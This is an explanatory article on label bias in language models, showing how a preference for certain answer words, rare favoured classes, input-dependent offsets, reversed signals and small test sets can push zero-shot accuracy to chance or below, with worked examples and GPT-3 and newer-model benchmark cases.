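# Label bias in language models and why zero-shot classification accuracy can fall below chance

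## How does a language model classify text without examples, and what score counts as chance?

Label bias is a language model's preference for some answer words over others, regardless of the input. Zero-shot classification means prompting a model to sort texts into classes without giving it labelled examples. In this setting, a strong enough label bias can reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing or lower, even when the model's probabilities separate the classes well. Much of the early work on the problem concerned GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but researchers still find the effect in newer open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3.

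### From a prompt to a decision

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It has no list of classes, so a classifier's user has to supply them as possible continuations. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) describes the steps: putting the input into a prompt that states the task, picking a word to stand for each class, called a label word, and choosing the class whose label word gets the highest probability.

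SST-2, a standard test set, consists of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt for it that has "Review:", then the text, then "Sentiment:" on a new line with nothing after it. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the label words "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. In a made-up example, a lukewarm review gets 12% for "Positive" and 6% for "Negative", and the other 82% goes to tokens that the evaluator ignores. The evaluator picks "Positive", and if it rescales the two probabilities to add up to one, the probability of "Positive" is 0.67.

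A model may treat "Yes" with a leading space and "Yes" without one as different tokens, so *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) adds their probabilities. A label word split into several tokens is at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies its score by another probability below one. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) corrects for length in such cases, and *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) averages the log-probability over the label's tokens.

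The evaluator is also free to choose the wording. Liusie and colleagues tried 25 pairs of label words with each of six prompt templates on FlanT5-large, an instruction-tuned Google model. Across these settings, which differed only in the wording around the reviews, accuracy on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews averaged 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

Logarithms make the comparison easier to handle. The log-odds gap for an input x is

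gap(x) = log p("Positive" | x) − log p("Negative" | x)

For the lukewarm review, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The gap is above zero exactly when "Positive" has the higher probability, so picking the more probable word is the same as checking the gap's sign. This is the uncalibrated decision, and uncalibrated accuracy is the share of test items it gets right. The threshold of zero, which corresponds to 0.50 on the rescaled probability, is implicit in the rule and not fitted to data. Burns and colleagues make the threshold explicit. The usual rule picks the positive class if l₊ > l₋, where l₊ and l₋ are the scores of the label words. Their more general rule picks it if l₊ > l₋ + γ, which reduces to the usual rule when γ is zero.

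### The offset

Reif and Schwartz describe label bias as a tendency to assign higher probability to certain answers regardless of the input. In terms of the gap, that is a constant added to whatever the review itself contributes:

gap(x) = evidence(x) + offset

A positive offset favours the label "Positive", and a negative offset favours "Negative". The equation is a simplification, since a model outputs only the sum and its preference could well vary with the length or style of the input. Zhao and colleagues found it a fairly good approximation for GPT-3, where the biases they studied typically amounted to "a simple shift" in the output distribution. The offset is also specific to the combination of model, prompt, task and label words. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction fitted to one model, dataset or prompt seldom worked for another.

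Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 random reviews under one SST-2 prompt. GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a high probability for negative reviews, so the default threshold of 0.50 produced frequent false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. On the log-odds scale, 0.68 is a gap of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, which is a reasonable estimate of the offset for that prompt. The lukewarm review from before has a gap of 0.69, which is below this offset, so its label would switch from "Positive" to "Negative". Liusie and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying each label word's probability by a weight. Here, a weight of about 2.1 on "Negative" would be equivalent to the 0.68 threshold.

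The 94% is the highest accuracy that moving the threshold can achieve with this prompt, and finding the best threshold takes labelled data. The paper is also mostly about prompts that contain a few worked examples, so the 94% is better evidence that an offset exists than of zero-shot ability. With no examples in the prompt, uncalibrated accuracy on SST-2 was 57.2% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 71.6% for the 175-billion-parameter one.

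Label bias is easiest to see in the predicted share, the fraction of inputs to which the model assigns a given label. Bhatt and Ivanova track it separately from accuracy, on test sets with equally common classes. One test set, from a dataset named bAbI, consists of simple reading questions, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after a sentence about her going to the park. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had a predicted share 41 points away from an even split, so it gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. Its accuracy was 59.0%, the highest possible at that share, with 50 points from the answer it usually gave and 9 from the other. The other answer must therefore have been right practically every time the model gave it.

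A small tilt in the probabilities can produce lopsided answers. Reif and Schwartz point out that a model with average probabilities of 55% and 45% for two labels could give the same answer on every item, if the preferred label always comes out slightly ahead.

### Two things called calibration

Zhao and colleagues named their correction for this shift "calibration", by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale. The word already had a different meaning in machine learning. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. In *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023) distinguish this "model calibration" from "task calibration", which removes a systematic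 preference for some classes. In the literature on label bias, "calibration" alone usually means task calibration, which is done by correcting the label scores before choosing an answer.

Temperature scaling, the most popular method for fixing confidence, does nothing about label bias. It divides every score by the same positive number T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the gap between two labels' scores becomes gap/T, which has the same sign. For the lukewarm review, T = 2 lowers the probability of "Positive" from 0.67 to 0.59, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.80. A very large T brings it close to 0.50 but never below, so the prediction is "Positive" at every T.

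Temperature scaling can change a model's confidence without changing its predictions. Guo and colleagues used it on one image classifier to cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26%, and every prediction stayed the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among corrections that are linear in the scores (multiply by a matrix, then add a constant for each class), temperature scaling is the only one that never changes which class wins. A correction that removes label bias must be able to change the winner. The simplest way is to add a different constant to each label's score, which shifts the gap between two labels by the difference between their constants. Ma and colleagues reweighted the classes in this way for Whisper large-v2, a speech-recognition model that they used as a zero-shot audio classifier, and average accuracy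 over eight datasets rose from 30.0% to 48.2%.

The temperature T leaves the order of the labels unchanged as long as it rescales the finished label scores. Text generators normally apply a temperature at each token instead, and Mattei and Loureiro explain that this is generally not equivalent to rescaling whole sequences. The order could therefore change when label words have several tokens, but this would not reliably cancel an offset.

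### What counts as chance

Accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, and "chance" can mean several different numbers. For example, a test set might contain 100 reviews, 30 positive and 70 negative.

Uniform chance is the expected accuracy of random guessing among k classes, which is 1/k regardless of the mix of classes. Here it is 50%, since a coin flip gets, on average, half of the 30 "Positive" examples and half of the 70 "Negative" examples right. A constant-answer score is the accuracy from giving the same answer every time, which is 30% for "Positive" and 70% for "Negative". The majority-class score is the highest of these, 70%.

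Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, mentions another baseline, which is to guess at random in proportion to how common the classes are. On this test set, its expected accuracy is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. A guesser who ignores the text and answers "Positive" a fraction q of the time has an expected accuracy of 0.7 − 0.4q, which ranges from 30% to 70% depending on q.

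"Below chance" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies the reference score. On the 30/70 set, an accuracy of 60% is higher than the 50% expected from a coin flip but lower than the 70% from always answering "Negative". An accuracy of 35% is lower than the coin flip but higher than the 30% from always answering "Positive". When a test set has k equally common classes, all three reference scores are 1/k, so the ambiguity disappears. Opitz notes that accuracy always depends on the dataset's class shares. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that correct answers on the majority class can hide poor detection of the minority.

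Many papers report macro-F1 instead, partly for this reason. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. It has its own chance levels, and they do not fall in the same order as those for accuracy. For the 30/70 set the expected values are roughly:

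| Guesser that ignores the text | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip | 50% | 48% |
| Always "Positive" | 30% | 23% |
| Always "Negative" | 70% | 41% |
| Random, in 30/70 proportion | 58% | 50% |

The constant answer "Negative" has the best accuracy of the four but only the third-best macro-F1, because the class it never predicts contributes an F1 of zero. The penalty is steeper with more classes. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, a constant answer gets 25% accuracy if the topics are equally common, but a macro-F1 of only 10%. That 10% is the baseline for results like the one in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached a zero-shot macro-F1 of 58.5% on AG News from raw label probabilities. Opitz found that a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, is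 also called "macro F1", and the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unlike accuracy and macro-F1, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, an interpretation that *Resolving power* (2023) traces back to work on signal detection in the 1960s. With the log-odds gap as the score, adding the same offset to every review can change accuracy but not AUROC, because the reviews stay in the same order. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the class shares. Liu and colleagues caution that AUROC can still look too good when positives are very rare, because even a large number of false positives is then a small fraction of all the negatives and barely changes the curve.

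## How can a preference for one answer push accuracy to chance or below it?

Accuracy on a two-class test set is a weighted average of the recalls of the two classes. If a fraction π of the test set is positive, then

accuracy = π × recall(positive) + (1 − π) × recall(negative)

An offset towards "Positive" raises the recall of the positive class and lowers the recall of the negative class. Whether accuracy falls depends on how much each recall changes and on the class shares. If the offset is so large that the model always answers "Positive", the recalls are 1 and 0, and accuracy equals π, the share of positive examples.

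### A constant offset on a balanced set

When the two classes are equally common, the formula becomes

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the same as recall(positive), and the false positive rate is the share of negative reviews that the model labels "Positive". Accuracy is below 50% only if the model answers "Positive" more often for negative reviews than for positive ones.

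The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives an example with 10 positive and 10 negative items. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts 7 positives and 3 negatives, so its accuracy is 70%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 leaves 6 positives and 1 negative, for 75% accuracy. Lowering it to 0.1 accepts all 10 positives but also 8 negatives, for 60%, and a threshold of zero accepts everything, for 50%.

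Adding the same offset to every log-odds gap is equivalent to shifting the threshold, so it moves the model along its ROC curve without changing the curve. A classifier that ignores the input has equal true and false positive rates, which puts it on the diagonal. As long as the curve stays on or above the diagonal, no constant offset can push accuracy on a balanced set below 50%. As the offset grows, the model eventually gives every input the same answer, and its accuracy is exactly 50%.

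An artificial example shows how quickly accuracy can fall. Suppose the gap is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, plus an offset b and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, because some reviews are clearer than others. The model answers "Positive" when the total is above zero. Recall is then Φ(1 + b) for the positive class and Φ(1 − b) for the negative class, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three test sets, which differ only in how common the favoured class is.

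| Offset b | Recall, favoured class | Recall, other class | Accuracy, favoured class 50% | Accuracy, favoured class 30% | Accuracy, favoured class 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 64.3% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.3% | 51.1% | 31.6% | 70.7% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. On the balanced set, an offset of 3 lowers accuracy to barely above chance, but a better threshold would bring it back to 84.1%.

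The predicted share alone limits accuracy. Suppose a model answers "Positive" for a fraction p of a balanced set of reviews, with p above one half. At best, it correctly labels all the positive reviews, which make up half the set, and every review it calls "Negative", which is a fraction 1 − p. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write this ceiling as 0.5 + min(p, 1 − p). The same counting gives a floor of 0.5 − min(p, 1 − p). A model that answers "Positive" 95% of the time scores between 45% and 55% on any balanced set, however well or badly its probabilities separate the classes. In the example, an offset of 2 gives a predicted share of 92%, and accuracy is within 0.1 points of the 58% ceiling.

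A model that scores 35% on a balanced two-label set must choose each label between 15% and 85% of the time, so it can't be giving nearly the same answer every time.

### Is the offset really separate from the signal?

The derivation assumes that a model's ability to tell the classes apart and its preference for one answer are two different quantities. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, makes the same split. It calls the ability sensitivity (d′) and the preference the criterion (c). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas

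d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

where H is the true positive rate, FA is the false positive rate and z is the inverse of Φ. In the example above, d′ is 2 in every row and c is −b, so the criterion is just the offset with its sign flipped.

Dong and colleagues also have evidence that sensitivity and the criterion can move separately in real models. They asked models whether using a given tool makes sense in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They shifted a model's readiness to say "Yes" by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, then trained the model to imitate this altered copy of itself. In four models, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity. However, the criterion includes more than label bias. When they reversed the question so that "No" meant using the tool, the bias in four of 16 models turned out to be mostly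 a preference for the word "No", while the other 12 remained reluctant to use the tool whichever word meant using it.

Guo and Yuan tested the idea of one shared offset more directly. They gave five open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters a prompt with eight worked examples, using 20 different pairs of label words. In 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label pair that they could score, the model gave mostly one answer. For each combination, they then subtracted the average gap over the test queries from every gap. This balanced the answers in all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36. Subtracting the average balances the answers almost automatically, so the restored accuracy is stronger evidence. In the other nine cases, the remaining gaps carried no usable information about the query, and other ways of estimating the offset repaired only one of them.

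The derivation has a caveat, because part of the ROC curve can lie below the diagonal even when the AUROC is above 0.5. Suppose that in the example the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for the negative reviews and 1 for the positive ones. The AUROC is still above 0.5, at 0.74. But with an offset of −3, the model answers "Positive" for 2.3% of the positive reviews and 9.1% of the negative ones, and its accuracy on a balanced set is 46.6%. So a constant offset can push accuracy slightly below 50%, though the loss is small because the model gives almost the same answer every time.

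For accuracy to fall well below uniform chance, a preference for one label must combine with another factor. The favoured label may be rare in the test set, the offset may vary with the input in a way that works against the right answer, or the signal itself may favour wrong labels. If the test set is small, luck can also be enough.

### The favoured label is rare

This is the simplest way for label bias to produce a very low score, and the table above shows it. When the favoured class is 30% of the test set, accuracy is 41.1% with an offset of 2 and 31.6% with an offset of 3. With an offset of 2, accuracy drops below 50% once the favoured class makes up less than about 41% of the set. With an offset of 3, the cutoff is about 49%, so nearly any imbalance against the favoured class is enough.

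The effect of an offset on accuracy depends heavily on which class it favours. If the favoured class makes up 70% of the set, the same offset of 2 gives 74.7%, which looks respectable. A small offset towards the common class even improves accuracy. On the 70/30 set, the best value of b is about 0.42, which gives 86.1%, two points better than no offset.

Dong and colleagues report two models with opposite preferences on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model correctly decides when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the recalls on the two classes) are nearly equal, at 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Plain accuracy would favour Phi-3.5-mini on a test set where most examples need the tool, and gemma-2-9b on one where few do.

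On some tasks, zero-shot models' preferences often differ from the true class shares by enough to matter, while on others they hardly differ. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, averaged the probabilities that several models assigned to each class and compared the result with the actual class shares. They used total-variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match. The distance was at most 0.033 for every zero-shot system on CLINC150, a set of user requests sorted by intent, but 0.17 to 0.38 on a financial sentiment set and 0.23 to 0.27 on the hate-speech set HateXplain. These distances don't show that any system scored below chance. They are also based on average probabilities, and the models' answers could be more lopsided.

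A more extreme example comes from *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies video models, not label words. It uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside benchmark, accuracy was 13.8% with the threshold carried over from the original data and 86.8% with a threshold chosen for the new data. The two figures add up to 100.6%. This would happen if the old threshold made the probe give the rare answer nearly every time and the new one made it give the common answer nearly every time. If so, 86.8% is close to the score for always giving the common answer, and the probe hardly improved. The sum could also be a coincidence, and only the share of predictions that went to each answer would show which explanation is right.

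### The offset depends on the input

So far the offset has been the same for every input. If it varies with an input feature, such as length or style, and that feature correlates with the class, accuracy can fall well below 50% even on a balanced set.

For example, suppose a model has an offset of +2 for long reviews and −2 for short ones, with the same signal and noise as before. Half of the reviews in the test set are long. 80% of the long reviews are negative and 80% of the short ones are positive, so the test set is balanced overall. The offset favours "Positive" for long reviews, but only 20% of them are positive, and the model's accuracy on them is 32.7%. By symmetry, its accuracy on short reviews is the same, so it scores 32.7% on the whole test set.

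The usual warning sign is missing in this case because the model answers "Positive" for exactly half of the reviews, so the predicted share looks perfect. The AUROC over the whole set is 0.39, which suggests a reversed signal, but it is 0.92 within the long reviews and within the short reviews. Splitting the test set by length would reveal the problem, but an evaluator would have to think of length first. Correcting with a single constant would not help, because the average offset is already zero. Multiple-choice tests can go wrong in a related way when the model gives high scores to the wrong options for reasons unrelated to the question.

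### The signal is reversed

A model's evidence can also point in the wrong direction. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) uses signal detection theory to argue that a preference for one answer shifts the criterion equally for all texts, so it can't make the evidence for a class stronger in texts outside that class than in texts that belong to it. Sensitivity below chance therefore means that the evidence ranks the texts in the wrong order. This holds for a constant preference, but the review-length example shows that an offset that varies with the input can also push measured sensitivity below chance.

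Laubrock's study tests whether language models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. In pilot work, four commercial models judged chat messages under five versions of a prompt and rated their confidence. None of them labeled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, but their confidence ratings differed widely. For Claude Opus 4.6, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so the ratings usually ranked AI messages as more likely to be AI than human ones, and the main problem was a strong preference for "human". For GPT-5.4-mini, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.34, so the ranking was mostly reversed. The study's final chat corpus has 61 human messages and 239 AI messages. On that mix, a model that labels 16% of the AI messages correctly can't score above 33% accuracy, whichever of the two problems it has.

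One of Laubrock's experiments also shows how a reversal can happen. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers on newspaper and textbook texts but inverted them on the chat messages, because the patterns it learned from news indicated the opposite label in chats.

Reversals can be stable across models. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) examines scores, computed from language models' internal states, that are meant to flag unusual inputs. The AUROC was below 0.5 on two of its four tasks, which involved toxic chat and hate speech. Across five models, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons and was at chance in the other. This is evidence that a reversal doesn't depend on the model, but because all five models faced the same tasks, it is weaker evidence of how often reversals would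 occur on other tasks.

A strong offset hides a reversal by pulling accuracy up towards chance. If the signs in the worked example are flipped, so that positive reviews get −1 and negative ones +1, accuracy on a balanced set is 15.9% without an offset, 42.1% with an offset of 2, and 48.9% with an offset of 3. The last figure looks like slightly unlucky guessing, but removing the offset would lower it to 15.9%. Swapping the two answers would then raise accuracy to 84.1%, though the evaluator needs some labelled data to know that a swap is called for.

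### The test set is small

A model with a true accuracy of 50% will score below 50% about half of the time. How far below depends on the number of test items. If the items are independent, the standard error of an accuracy θ measured on n items is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). At θ = 0.5 this gives:

| Test items | Standard error | Chance of scoring 44% or lower with a true accuracy of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
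| 50 | 7.1 points | 24% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | less than 0.01% |

An accuracy of 44% warrants looking for a cause when the test has 1,000 items, but not when it has 50. Benchmarks with many subtasks need extra care, because a model that guesses on 20 subtasks of 50 questions each should score 44% or lower on about five of them.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found with simulated data that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question wrong, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 22 right answers out of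 50, the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 58%, which includes 50%.

Test questions are often not independent, for instance when several are about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can make standard errors more than three times as large. With a threefold increase, a 300-question test would have a standard error of almost 9 points, larger than that of a test with 50 independent questions.

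For a model with a strong label bias, the formula can err in the other direction. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. With an offset of 3 in the worked example and 25 items of each class, the standard error is only 1.5 points, compared with 7.1 for a model that guesses at random. So sampling error can't explain a score of 44% from a model that gives one answer almost every time on an exactly balanced set. If the 50 items were drawn at random, the number of positives would vary too, and the standard error would be 7.1 points.

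### Macro-F1 can fall below chance when accuracy cannot

On a balanced set, a constant answer and a coin flip have the same expected accuracy but different macro-F1 scores. Opitz derives a formula for any classifier that ignores its input:

macro-F1 = (1/k) × Σ 2pᵢzᵢ / (pᵢ + zᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of class i in the test set and zᵢ is its predicted share. For a constant answer on two balanced classes, the class that the model always predicts contributes 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 and the other contributes 0, so macro-F1 is 0.33. For a coin flip, each class contributes 0.5, so macro-F1 is 0.5.

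A constant offset can therefore take macro-F1 below 0.5 on a balanced set, even when the ROC curve is good. In the worked example, an offset of 2 gives a macro-F1 of 0.49 and an accuracy of 57.9%, and an offset of 3 gives a macro-F1 of 0.36 and an accuracy of 51.1%. A macro-F1 of 0.36 is slightly better than the 0.33 of a constant answer, although comparing it with the 0.5 of a coin flip would make the model look worse than chance.

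On k equally common classes, a uniform guesser has a macro-F1 of about 1/k, while a constant answer gets 2/(k(k + 1)). For four classes, the constant answer's score is the 10% already given for AG News. For 14 classes it is 1.0%, against 7.1% for the guesser. Scores this low make a constant answer fairly easy to recognise in published tables. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* reports zero-shot macro-F1 for contextual calibration, a correction method, of 10.0% on AG News and 1.0% on the 14-class DBpedia, with the same figures for Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. The corrected models probably gave one answer almost every time. Llama 3.1's raw probabilities had scored 58.5% and 36.8% on these two sets, so here the correction gave much worse results than leaving the bias in place.

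Opitz shows that macro recall, the plain average of the recalls, equals 1/k for every classifier that ignores its input, whatever the class shares, and that it is the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common. With an offset of 2, the model in the worked example has a macro recall of 57.9% on both the balanced set and the set where the favoured class makes up 30%, although its accuracy on the second set is 41.1%. Macro recall removes the effect of a rare favoured label, but not that of a reversed signal or of an offset that follows the wrong class.

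Another check compares the model's accuracy with that of a guesser who ignores the text but gives each answer as often as the model does. For the model with 41.1% accuracy, which picks the favoured label 89% of the time, the guesser would get 34.5%. Cohen's kappa rescales the difference between the two accuracies so that 0 means no better than the guesser and 1 means perfect, and here it is 0.10.

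## Which benchmarks have produced scores below chance, and what lay behind each?

The best-known scores below chance come from GPT-3 on fixed-label benchmarks, where every question has the same set of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on several of these without worked examples, before and after contextual calibration, which estimates the model's bias toward each label from content-free inputs such as "N/A" and corrects for it. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used different prompts and a different correction, which divides each label's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt. They also recorded which label each model prefers after the generic prompt alone. Because that prompt is the same for every question, the model always gives the same answer, and its accuracy is the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

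GPT-3 is no longer available, so these figures are history, but they are still the standard examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 size | Prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected | Constant answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 2.7B | Zhao and colleagues | 44.8% | 49.5% | 47.3%, 52.7% |
| RTE | 2.7B | Holtzman and colleagues | 48.7% | 51.6% | 47.3%, 52.7% |
| CommitmentBank | 175B | Zhao and colleagues | 30.4% | 48.2% | 8.9% for the rarest label |
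| CommitmentBank | 175B | Holtzman and colleagues | 48.2% | 50.0% | 8.9% for the rarest label |
| BoolQ | 2.7B | Holtzman and colleagues | 58.5% | 53.5% | 37.8%, 62.2% |
| BoolQ | 175B | Holtzman and colleagues | 62.5% | 64.0% | 37.8%, 62.2% |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | Zhao and colleagues | 57.2% | 71.4% | about 50% |
| SST-2 | 6.7B | Holtzman and colleagues | 54.5% | 80.0% | about 50% |

### RTE

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The smallest GPT-3 model in the table scored 44.8%, which is below chance and below what it would have scored by always giving the same answer, whichever answer that was. Calibration raised the score to 49.5%, which is better than always giving the less common answer but worse than always giving the more common one. Holtzman's prompt and correction gave 51.6%, also below the score for the more common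 answer, so neither result shows any skill at the task.

The 44.8% score on RTE may be sampling noise. The zero-shot RTE percentages in both papers match whole numbers of right answers out of 277, so the test almost certainly had 277 items, of which the model got 124 right. Random guessing has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points on a test that size, and would get 124 or fewer right about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real effect, and weaker still because RTE is one of six classification tasks in the paper and stands out only for its low score.

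The score is less surprising if the model preferred the rarer label. For example, a model with no skill that gave the rarer label for 212 items and the other label for 65 would get about 34 of the 65 right, and 134 or 135 right overall. If it got only 29 of the 65 right, its total would be 124. The 2.7B model preferred the rarer label after Holtzman's generic prompt, although Zhao's prompt may have produced a different preference.

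With four worked examples in the prompt, the same model averaged 44.0% over five different sets of examples, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, and calibration raised the average to 54.5%. This is evidence that the low score was not pure luck, but all five runs used the same test items, so they are not independent confirmations.

The 175B model had some skill on RTE. With Holtzman's prompt, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 64.3%, almost four standard errors above the score from always giving the more common label. With Zhao's prompt, it scored 57.8% both before and after calibration.

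### CommitmentBank

CommitmentBank is a similar task with a third label, "neutral", so uniform chance is 33.3%. The 175B model scored 30.4%, compared with 44.8% on RTE. The percentages match whole numbers out of 56, so the model got 17 items right. With so few items, the standard error for a guesser is 6.3 points, and the model's score is only half a standard error below uniform chance.

After the generic prompt, all four sizes of GPT-3 preferred a label that is right for only 5 of the 56 items. The other 51 items belong to two classes, so the larger class has at least 26 items, and always choosing it scores at least 46.4%. A model that often gave the rarest label would easily fall to 30%. Neither paper reports how often the models predicted each label, so this explanation is likely but not established.

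Calibration raised the score to 48.2%, or 27 correct items, at most one more than always choosing the majority class would get. The 18-point gain is therefore no evidence that the model could do the task. Holtzman's prompt also scored 48.2% without correction, so changing the wording helped just as much.

### BoolQ

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about short passages. The more common answer is correct 62.2% of the time and the other 37.8%. After the generic prompt, the 2.7B and 13B models favored the more common answer, while the 6.7B and 175B models favored the less common one. This preference showed no trend with model size, but a model that always gives the more common answer scores 24 points higher than one that always gives the other.

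None of the scores with real questions was below 50%, but most were below the majority-class baseline. Holtzman and colleagues' table shows that the largest model beat this baseline both with their correction (64.0%) and without it (62.5%), although they write that only the corrected score did. The uncorrected score's 0.3-point margin means little, since a test would need about 26,000 questions for a standard error of 0.3 points.

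Their explanation is that BoolQ takes more reasoning than GPT-3 was capable of. Removing label bias can't help much in that case, and it can hurt. The 2.7B model, which preferred the common answer after a generic prompt, dropped from 58.5% to 53.5% with the correction. The 6.7B model preferred the rare answer after the generic prompt but scored 61.0% on the real questions, with or without the correction. If its preference had carried over at full strength, it would have scored close to 37.8%. So a model's preference after a generic prompt only imperfectly predicts its answers to real questions.

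### SST-2 and its five-class version

On SST-2, by contrast, GPT-3 never scored below 50%, as expected for a balanced set, but the corrections revealed a lot of ability. They raised the 6.7B model's accuracy from 54.5%, close to guessing, to 80.0%. That gain was partly due to a lucky choice of prompt, however. Over 15 prompts, the same model averaged 59.5% before correction and 67.9% after, with standard deviations of more than 10 points.

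Newer models can behave the same way. For example, a Llama 3.1 base model scored 59.0% on bAbI with two worked examples in its prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova corrected it by subtracting each answer's average log-probability, measured on 100 held-out questions with equally common answers. Accuracy rose to 87.9%, and the model's predictions came within about a point of an even split.

SST-5 sorts the same kind of review into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and here GPT-3 13B did fall below uniform chance, scoring 18.6%. Holtzman's correction raised this only to 19.1%, while averaging the log-probability over each label's tokens raised it to 29.6%. Averaging changes the ranking only when labels differ in length, so label length was probably the main problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar problem for Mistral 7B, whose zero-shot macro-F1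 on SST-5 was 14.0% from raw probabilities, compared with roughly 20% for a uniform guesser. Correcting for both length and label bias raised it to 26.4%.

### Yes/no questions about logic

The lowest scores for recent models come from negated yes/no questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and took the first word of the answer. Each inference also appears in a negated form that reverses the right answer, worded as "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it not correct that...?", or the same with "valid" in place of "correct".

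Of the 15 question templates, 11 describe valid inferences and 4 describe invalid ones, so "No" is the right answer to 73.3% of the negated questions and "Yes" to 26.7%.

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect/invalid" | Share of "Yes" | Accuracy, "not correct/not valid" | Share of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 10.0% | 20.8% | 66.4% |
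| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 9.9% | 13.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26.1% | 98.3% | 25.9% | 98.3% |
| Always "Yes" | 26.7% | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 32B is clearly biased toward a label that is rare in the data. It answers "Yes" to almost everything under both wordings and scores almost exactly what it would by always answering "Yes".

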